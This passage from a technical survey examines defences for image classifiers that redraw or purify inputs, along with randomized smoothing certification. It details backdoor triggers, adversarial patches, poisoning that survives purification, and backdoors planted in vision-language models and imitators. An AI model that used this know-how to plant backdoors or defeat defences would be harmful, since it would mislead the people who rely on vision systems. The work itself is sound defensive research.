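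If the evaluator finds no wrong drawings for 200 photographs, the 95% interval for the failure rate still reaches 1.9%, and it applies only to the attacks tested. Publishing the attacked photographs would let other people test each new version of the imitator by generating only the drawings, though a fair test would also need newly computed attacks.

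## Testing with triggers, patches and objects that are part of the scene

The attacks on the imitator described above make faint changes to the pixels. An attacker can also put something in plain view, such as a sticker, a word or an ordinary object. The defense then works only if the regenerated image leaves out the harmful element or changes it enough to make it harmless. This is easy for a white square in the corner, but much harder for something that belongs to the scene.

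### Why redrawing removes a white square

The published test used a 32 × 32 white square with the letters "AI". The square completely defeated JPEG and DiffPure, but imitation scored 94% and 96%. It covers about 2% of the picture and exactly four of the classifier's 196 patches.

JPEG rounds fine patterns most heavily, but a plain white block has only an average brightness, which JPEG keeps even at very low quality.

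Diffusion noise hides single pixels but not large shapes, such as a white square of 32 × 32 pixels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average over the square's 1,024 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.3/√1,024 ≈ 0.009. The square is 0.5 brighter than a mid-grey background, which is more than 50 times as much. Real photographs also contain white labels and signs, so the denoising network can rebuild the square as ordinary content.

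The imitator is told to draw only the main object, so its instructions don't call for the square. If it draws the square anyway but moves it or leaves out the letters, the copy may not trigger the backdoor. Chang and colleagues do not count how many drawings still contained a square.

The method therefore depends on the trigger being irrelevant to the object. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, make the same assumption for a different defence, and describe triggers as "irrelevant to the content". But the attacker chooses the trigger. Let k be the chance that the drawing keeps it, and h the chance that the backdoor responds to the drawn version. The attack then succeeds with probability

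k · h.

The value of k is probably close to zero for a corner square, but it could be close to one for a trigger that is part of the object. A high h is also realistic, since the traffic-sign backdoor that Gu and colleagues built responded to a real Post-it on a real stop sign.

### Objects, words and edits that change the meaning

Suppose an attacker has trained a face-recognition system to label anyone wearing a certain style of sunglasses as the building's manager. A faithful regenerated image shows the same person in the same sunglasses, so the backdoor still works. Removing the sunglasses would prevent this, but the imitator would then have to invent the person's eyes. Regeneration is poorly suited to face recognition anyway, because the system has to identify one particular face.

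A sticker on a road sign is less clear-cut, because the sign is the main object and the prompt does not specify whether the sticker is one of its "defining characteristics". An imitator that omits the sticker protects the classifier, but it might also omit a small plate that limits the sign to certain hours, which matters to a driver. A builder could ask for drawings without stickers, but this helps only against stickers.

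Printed words threaten the imitator more than the classifier. If a golf ball has a label that reads "gas pump", the word probably has little effect on an ordinary image classifier, which learned from pictures and class numbers. A vision-language model learned from pictures together with text, so the word may pull its description towards a gas pump. A faithful imitator should draw a golf ball with the same label. If it draws a gas pump instead, the defence has caused an error that the classifier alone would probably have avoided.

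Some classifiers, such as CLIP, also learned from text. A drawing that faithfully copies a misleading label can still fool them, so it should leave the word out. But words can also be the best evidence of what an object is, as on a medicine bottle. An attacker with only a pen can also write an instruction, such as "draw a gas pump". The published trigger contained the text "AI", which is not the name of any of the ten classes. Replacing it with "gas pump" would be a simple further test.

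An attacker can also change what a picture shows without changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues did this with small changes that altered the class according to people, and found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make this problem worse.

A few strokes of paint can change a speed limit sign from 30 to 80. A faithful imitator should draw 80, and a clear drawing might even help the classifier read the sign correctly. If the imitator treats the strokes as dirt and draws 30, the system reports a limit that the sign no longer shows. Prompting the imitator to ignore small marks therefore helps against stickers but causes errors when the marks change the number on the sign.

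The formula used by Chang and colleagues does not cover this case because it defines y as the label of the picture before the attack. A drawing of 30 would therefore count as a success. An evaluator has to ask people to label the altered picture, then score the drawing against their answer.

### Blurring or masking the picture and rebuilding it

Several defences remove triggers by damaging the picture and then repairing it. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes one called ZIP, which first blurs the picture, or applies a similar transformation, to destroy the trigger. A diffusion model then restores the lost content, guided by the blurred picture. ZIP needs no access to the classifier's weights and no examples of the trigger.

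The method of Sun, Pang and colleagues, BDMAE, tries to find the trigger and repair only that area. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, and works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into a grid of 14 × 14 squares, hide 75% of them at random, and let the network fill them in. Repeat this many times.
2. Give each square a score. The score rises if the filled-in version looks different from the original, or if hiding the square changes the classifier's label.
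3. Refine the scores by hiding groups of neighbouring squares, since most triggers are in one piece.
4. Replace the squares with the highest scores, combine the results from several thresholds, and classify the repaired picture.

On ten ImageNet classes, BDMAE reduced the share of triggered pictures that got the attacker's label from 89.2% to 3.9%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 89.5% to 83.9%. With 100 classes, it fell further, from 82.3% to 69.5%. One likely reason is that hiding part of a clean object can also change the label, so BDMAE sometimes paints over the object itself. Sunglasses on a face would cause the same problem.

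*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on Imagenette with a ResNet-34 classifier. The table shows how often the classifier gave triggered pictures the attacker's label. SampDetox, another diffusion-based defence, adds extra noise where it detects a visible trigger.

| Trigger | No defence | ZIP | BDMAE | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 patch | 97.1% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
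| 9 × 9 patch, trained to survive physical changes | 69.1% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 31.1% | 7.3% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 99.8% | 4.6% | 57.0% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| Faint cartoon elephant over the whole picture | 84.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.1% |

ZIP and SampDetox, which both use diffusion, remove the small patch. DiffPure also uses diffusion, but it failed completely in the imitation-game test. The size of the trigger may explain much of the difference. A 9 × 9 patch covers 0.12% of a 256 × 256 picture, about a sixteenth of the share that the white square covered. Blurring destroys small patterns most easily. In the tests by Sun, Pang and colleagues, DiffPure left the attacker's label on about 16% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures. None of these figures alone shows how well diffusion removes triggers in general.

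The classifier can also be wrong when the attack fails. With the cartoon elephant, only 0.7% of pictures got the attacker's label after BDMAE, but just 42.7% got the correct one, compared with 77.7% for SemPurify and 69.1% for ZIP. The elephant depicts a real thing but is unrelated to the photographed object, so it is still an easier case than sunglasses.

SemPurify comes closest to the imitation game because it uses a description. A tagging network lists what is in the picture, such as "church" and "tower", and supplies image features. The program blurs the picture, and a text-to-image model repairs it using the tags, the features and the blurred version. In one example with a trigger for the label "dog", the tags still described a church and did not include "dog".

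Yu and colleagues also ran the repair with only the tags or only the features. The figures below are for the 9 × 9 patch.

| Guidance besides the blurred picture | Clean accuracy | Attacker's label | Correct label with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 68.8% | 0.16% | 69.2% |
| Features only | 83.2% | 1.07% | 83.4% |
| Both | 83.2% | 0.99% | 83.2% |

This evidence helps in choosing between the text route and the image-feature route. Tags let through the least of the attack but reduced accuracy on clean pictures by about 14 points. A chatbot's description contains more detail than a list of tags, so it may reduce accuracy less.

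*BDFirewall* (2025) instead adapts the purification to how visible the trigger is. Yu and colleagues object that it needs some clean pictures, which a defender may not have, to set its thresholds.

The attackers in the SemPurify comparison did not plan for a purifier. An attacker who did could run the triggered training pictures through ZIP or an imitator before adding the false label. The classifier would then learn to respond to whatever remains of the trigger after purification.

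### DEFUSE: redrawing what the encoder reports

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses redrawing to detect backdoors in image encoders. A backdoored encoder produces normal features for clean pictures, but when a picture contains the trigger, it produces features that resemble those of the attacker's target, such as a banana. DEFUSE trains a diffusion model to draw pictures from the suspect encoder's features, so a photograph of a church that contains the trigger may come back as a banana. DEFUSE then uses a separate encoder, DINOv2, to measure how similar the drawing is to the photograph, and flags the photograph if the similarity is too low.

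DEFUSE works much like MirrorCheck, except that it generates images from features instead of words. Across seven backdoor attacks, its area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.81 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. For the easiest attack to catch, it caught 98.0% of triggered pictures, and 92.3% of its alarms were correct. For the hardest by that measure, it caught 75.5%, and 77.0% of its alarms were correct. When 1% of the pictures contained a trigger, DEFUSE remained effective against only one type of attack.

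For the adaptive test, Chen and colleagues added a perturbation that made the photograph and its drawing look more alike to DINOv2. They used 20 PGD steps with a limit of 16/255 and calculated gradients through the whole process. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Without such an attack, the AUROC was 0.90 to nearly 1.00 for three backdoors. The attack lowered it to 0.78, and adding Gaussian noise to the attacked pictures raised it to 0.90.

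The second figure, 0.90, is less reliable than the first because the attack was not adapted to the noise that the improved defence adds. An attacker who averaged gradients over many random samples of noise might lower it again. The paper's plot for this test also covers only 50 pictures.

DEFUSE works poorly as a purifier. When Chen and colleagues replaced triggered pictures with redrawn ones, the attacker's success rate fell from 95.2% to 8.0% for one backdoor and from 88.9% to 0% for another. But accuracy rose from 0% to only 22.0% and 28.4%, while the same encoders scored about 60% on clean pictures. A system that can withhold an answer could still use DEFUSE to flag triggered pictures.

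### Adversarial patches and 3DPure

An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous pattern designed to make a classifier give a wrong label. An attacker can print it and place it in the scene. If the patch is beside the object, an imitator should leave it out. If it is on the object, the imitator may copy it, but an inexact copy probably won't fool the classifier because the effect depends on the pattern's details. An attacker could instead design a patch to change the imitator's description, much as the patches in *CaptionFool* changed BLIP's captions.

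Päivänsalo, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Allegory of the Cave*, tested a defence called 3DPure against patches. Three of them also worked on the imitation game. 3DPure cuts the object out of its background, builds a three-dimensional model of it from the single photograph, and makes a new picture of the model from the same angle for CLIP to classify. A flat pattern that does not fit the object's shape is meant to disappear or break up in the new picture.

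The patches measured 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture. The table compares 3DPure with the best result from weak or strong JPEG and DiffPure. CO3D and Caltech101 contain everyday objects, and CUB contains 200 species of birds.

| Images | Clean: no defence | Clean: 3DPure | Patch on object: best rival | Patch on object: 3DPure | Patch anywhere: best rival | Patch anywhere: 3DPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
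| CO3D | 80.6% | 62.9% | 17.4% | 43.9% | 10.7% | 18.7% |
| Caltech101 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 28.3% | 60.4% | 34.6% | 25.6% |
| CUB | 64.2% | 41.0% | 6.6% | 18.3% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

3DPure does best when the patch is on the object, and does worse than strong JPEG compression on Caltech101 when the patch can go anywhere. Päivänsalo and colleagues had expected a patch on the object to be the worst case for their method. A freely placed patch may be a stronger attack, since it also does more damage to the undefended classifier. It might also interfere with the program that removes the background.

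Accuracy on the bird photographs, too, depended heavily on the choice of classes. When CLIP chose between six broad labels, such as "bird" and "car", 3DPure scored 99.5% on clean pictures and 97.0% with a patch on the bird. With 200 species, the scores were 41.0% and 18.3%. Both tests used photographs from the same collection, and the three-dimensional model was good enough to show a bird but often not its species.

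The attacks did not use gradients through the three-dimensional model, so the results do not cover an attacker who accounts for that model. The patches were also digital, whereas a real sticker lies on the object's surface, so an accurate model of the object would include it. Strong DiffPure was usually better than 3DPure against perturbations spread over the whole picture. Under ordinary PGD on CO3D, it scored 59.3%, against 43.0% for 3DPure.

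### A backdoor in the imitator

The defence adds a second model to the system, and that model can also have a backdoor. In an example from *BadToken* (2025), the correct description of a picture mentions two dogs, one in a Santa hat, but the backdoored model describes two cats, one in a Santa hat and the other in a bandana. On the text route, the generator would draw cats, and even a classifier without a backdoor would label them as cats. ZIP did not reliably stop this attack, and it did worst against patch triggers.

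The image generator can also be a target. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) deals with backdoors in diffusion models used as defences.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a large model by retraining only part of it. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. They used 3,000 examples to retrain only the adapter, which connects the image encoder to the language model. Across six types of attack, 82% to 100% of COCO pictures with a trigger made the model write a fixed phrase chosen by the attacker.

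Their remedy, OrthoPurify, repairs the weights instead of the picture. Let W be the suspect weights, W₀ the published weights from before the retraining, and ΔW = W − W₀ the change. The defender also retrains W₀ briefly on a few clean examples to see which directions an honest change would take. Directions in ΔW that lie more than 50° away from the honest ones are probably part of the backdoor. If the columns of D are these directions, the repaired weights are

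W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

With 64 clean examples, the defense reduced the attacker's success rate to 0% for both models in all the main captioning and question-answering tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that kept the backdoor's directions close to the benign ones. Lowering the threshold from 50° to 20° still removed the backdoor completely in that test, which used one model and one type of trigger. When the backdoor was in LLaVA's image encoder, the attacker's success rate fell from 96.9% to 6.8%.

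A builder who runs an open imitator could use this method if the original weights are available. With ChatGPT or another closed service, nobody outside the company can check or repair the weights. SemPurify has a similar weak point, because Yu and colleagues assume the tagging network is trustworthy. The builder can reduce the risk by using an encoder from an unrelated source to compare the drawing with the photograph, as DEFUSE and MirrorCheck do.

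### A set of triggers for a wider test

A test of the claim that the imitation game is a universal defence should include at least the following cases.

| Harmful element | Versions to include | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 9 × 9 to 64 × 64 pixels, in a corner and on the object | original class |
| Pattern over the whole picture | faint noise, a faint second picture, slight warping | original class |
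| Physical object | sunglasses, a hat or a toy, photographed in the scene | original class |
| Sticker on the object | a plain note on a road sign | original class |
| Printed word | the name of another class, or an instruction to draw it | original class |
| Printed patch | one designed against the classifier, one against an open captioning model | original class |
| Changed class | a small edit that changes the class according to people | new class |
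| Backdoor in the imitator | an open imitator trained to rename one class when it receives the trigger | original class |

The first four rows require a backdoored classifier for each trigger. The evaluator should also run the same photographs through a classifier without a backdoor, because a hat or a sticker can cause mistakes on its own. For each trigger, the evaluator should train one version of the classifier on poisoned pictures that the imitator has already redrawn.

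People should check every drawing for the trigger. This gives separate estimates of k, the share of drawings that keep the trigger, and h, the share of those drawings that get the attacker's label. If 150 of 200 drawings keep the trigger and 120 of those get the attacker's label, then k is 0.75, h is 0.80, and the attack succeeds on 60% of the photographs. A prompt that leaves out more of the scene would lower k, but the evaluator would have to check that it does not also remove real features, such as the painted strokes on the speed-limit sign.

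The evaluator should report each row separately. If a defence scores 95% on seven rows and 20% on the eighth, its average is about 86%, but an attacker who knows the results will use the eighth method and succeed four times out of five.

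## Getting a guarantee by adding noise before regeneration

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness, while randomised smoothing gives a lower limit. It adds heavy random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. A proof then rules out all attacks below a certain size, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the exact size. An imitator can be part of such a system, but it then has to draw at least dozens of pictures for each decision, and the guarantee covers only very small perturbations.

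### How a vote produces a radius

The method measures a perturbation by its length ‖δ‖₂, here with colour values from 0 to 1. The system works as follows:

1. Make a small batch of copies of the incoming picture and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value.
2. Run each noisy copy through the imitator and the classifier, and note the most common label, A.
3. Make n new noisy copies and count how many get the label A.
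4. From that count, calculate p, a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets A. The usual bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return A with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, return no label.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, with a fraction p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1.5 for p = 0.933.

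No perturbation shorter than R can change the label that would win a vote over unlimited noisy copies. The system calculates R around the picture it receives, so if the clean original lies within R of that picture, both get the same label. That label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that get the right label and an R of at least a given size.

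An attacker may also be able to split the vote so evenly that the system returns no label. Some clean pictures get no label either. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues got no label for 12% of ImageNet photographs using 100 votes and for 1% using 10,000 votes.

### Why an imitator can follow the noise

The theorem covers "any deterministic or random function" applied after the noise. This is because the proof uses only the fact that h(z), the probability that the rest of the system gives the noisy picture z the label A, averages at least p over the noise around x.

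An attack moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so the two clouds of noisy pictures differ only along the direction of δ. The worst possible h returns A for every noisy picture on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and never on the other side. That boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations towards it. The chance of A falls to

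Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, shows that no other h can lose more. A keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which is true when ‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For example, with p = 0.933, σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.5, the share of votes for A can fall from 93% to no lower than 69%.

The proof allows for the worst function, so h can contain a denoiser, a chatbot, an image generator or all three. The builder does not need the imitator's weights. In the notation of Chang and colleagues, the system replaces G(x', π) with G(x' + ε, π), where ε is the added noise, and repeats the whole process for each vote.

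### What 100 unanimous votes guarantee

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100 noisy copies get the same label. At 99.9% confidence,

p = 0.001^(1/100) ≈ 0.933, so R = 0.5 × 1.50 ≈ 0.75.

An 8/255 change to every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture has length

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2,

about 16 times the radius. Even a change of a single level has length 1.5 if it affects every value. Within 0.75, an attacker could change about 570 of the 150,528 values by 8 levels each.

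More votes raise p, but the radius grows slowly:

| Votes (σ = 0.5) | R if all agree | R if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

The right-hand column can never exceed 0.64, because extra votes only make the estimate of the 90% more precise. Even with perfect agreement, a radius of 12.2 would take about 10¹³¹ votes. Reaching that radius with 100 unanimous votes would require raising σ to about 8, eight times the full range from black to white, and no imitator could recognise an object through that much noise.

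If the system uses ten copies to choose the label and 100 to count votes, each decision takes 110 generated pictures, which cost about $6 at GPT Image 2's medium-quality price. The roughly 700 drawings in the published imitation-game test would be enough to certify six photographs. Counting 10,000 votes instead of 100 would roughly double the radius and cost about $530 per photograph.

It is also optimistic to assume that all 100 noisy copies get the same label. If each copy independently had a 95% chance of getting the right label, which is close to the published accuracy without added noise, all 100 would get it only 0.6% of the time.

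### What diffusion denoisers have certified

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this training by using a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise before a ready-made classifier labelled the picture. They chose the diffusion step whose noise level matched σ and had the model estimate the clean picture in a single pass. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 votes each, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 points above the previous record.

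The highest ImageNet figures found for 2025 and 2026 come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They noticed that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so it returns images that differ from the classifier's training photographs. They searched for noise that made the classifier's errors worse after denoising, and retrained the classifier on the resulting images.

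| Method | R ≥ 0.5 | R ≥ 1.0 | R ≥ 1.5 | R ≥ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the 95% interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 82% and includes the 2022 result. The difference at radius 1.5 is too large to be due to chance, although the classifiers also differed.

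*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level σ for each picture, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On ImageNet, the retrained system certified 60.6% of pictures at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. In the paper's comparison, the 2022 method with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at radii up to 1.5, certifying 64.4% at radius 0.5. It certified nothing at radius 2.0 because 10,000 votes cannot give a radius above 1.60 at that noise level.

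Other recent work tries to reduce the number of votes. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 votes each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Its method estimates the radius with a surrogate model instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast and higher certified accuracy. It calculates the effect of the noise from a locally linear approximation of the model. This requires access to the model's internals, so the method does not suit a closed imitator. The paper's CIFAR-10 result of 86.1% is for a radius of 0.5 that limits the sum of the changes to all colour values, so it cannot be compared with the figures above.

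### An imitator that receives noisy pictures

No published test shows how well an imitator recognises and redraws a picture with noise of σ = 0.5, which is about twice what DiffPure adds to ImageNet photographs at its usual setting. The guarantee would still be valid if the imitator failed, but p would be low and the system would mostly return no label or a small radius.

The diffusion results suggest how it might fail. Carlini and colleagues compared their single-pass denoiser with the full process of many small steps. The single pass gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures. The full process gave sharper pictures with invented details, and the classifier did worse on these. An imitator told to draw a photorealistic object may also invent details. The number of steps may not be the cause, though. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an 18-step process with no fresh randomness raised one classifier's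 accuracy from 64.0% to 73.0%.

Commercial image models accept ordinary picture files, which cannot store values below black or above white. At σ = 0.5, the noise pushes about a third of the values in a mid-grey area outside that range. The builder can clip these values or lower the contrast of the noisy picture until it fits, because the theorem allows any processing after the noise. A single-pass denoiser can also go between the noise and the imitator. If the denoiser's pictures still confuse the classifier, retraining the classifier may help. Jang and Kim (2024) found in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* that the classifier's confidence helps to identify pictures with invented content, and they used it to choose training pictures.

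The builder could also redraw each noisy copy several times and count the majority label as one vote. In a related test with a diffusion model, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that redrawing each copy five times instead of once raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Taking the majority makes an already likely label more likely, which helps on easy pictures. With an imitator, five redrawings would also take five times as much computation.

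Voting before generating an image takes less computation. A vision-language model picks a name from the classifier's list for the object in each noisy copy, and the generator draws one picture from the winning name alone. An attack within the radius cannot change the name that would win a vote over unlimited noisy copies, so the generator gets the same prompt. However, the drawing step adds no protection, as with any picture drawn from a class name alone.

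Smoothing a vision-language model is practical on a builder's own hardware. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) smoothed LLaVA 1.6 at σ = 0.5 in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. A second model judged whether each answer to a harmful request was itself harmful, and those judgments were the votes. On four A100 GPUs, 100 votes took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. On average, 100 votes gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 votes and half the radius from 10,000, which is similar to the unanimous case in the table above.

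### Randomness, refusals and model updates

The calculation of p is valid only under certain conditions:

- The system draws new noise for every vote, and the attacker cannot predict it. An attacker who knew the 100 noise patterns in advance could design a perturbation for those patterns.
- The imitator sees only the noisy copy, in a fresh session. If one conversation contained all 100 copies, the imitator could in effect average them, which would cut the noise to a tenth.
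- A refusal counts as a vote against A. If the system discarded refused copies and drew new noise, an attacker could influence which copies entered the vote.
- The imitator, prompt and classifier stay the same throughout the vote.

The imitator's own randomness does not invalidate the guarantee if it is independent from one vote to the next. A service that sends each request at random to one of two model versions, in fixed proportions, also meets the conditions. The conditions fail if the provider replaces the model halfway through the vote, because the early and late votes come from different systems.

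If the model is updated after the vote, the result still holds for the old version but does not cover how the new version would label the same picture. If the provider neither announces updates nor offers a fixed version, the builder cannot be sure that the conditions hold. A builder who runs the model locally avoids this problem, and the guarantee still holds even if an attacker obtains the weights.

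Even when every condition holds, the 99.9% confidence level allows about one false radius in 1,000. An attacker who can submit the same picture thousands of times may eventually get one, so the builder should limit the number of attempts or require higher confidence.

### Changes outside the radius

A length limit suits faint noise but not visible marks. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.7, more than twice the radius from 100 unanimous votes. The 32 × 32 white square from the published backdoor test has a length of about 28 on a mid-grey background. The imitator may well leave the square out, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. No proof that uses only p could extend the guarantee, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for every perturbation longer than R, some function with the same p would change its answer.

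The guarantee applies to a system with a backdoor if the trigger changes the picture by less than the radius around the clean picture. Most triggers change it by much more. With the sunglasses backdoor, for example, all 100 noisy copies may get the manager's label, and the system would return the wrong name with a radius of 0.75. A backdoor in the imitator can cause the same error.

Edits that change an image's meaning usually fall outside the radius too. The repainted speed-limit sign differs greatly from the original in many pixels, so the theorem does not show whether the system will read the new number. If such an edit were small enough to fall within the radius, the guarantee would be harmful, because the system would keep the old label after the correct answer had changed.
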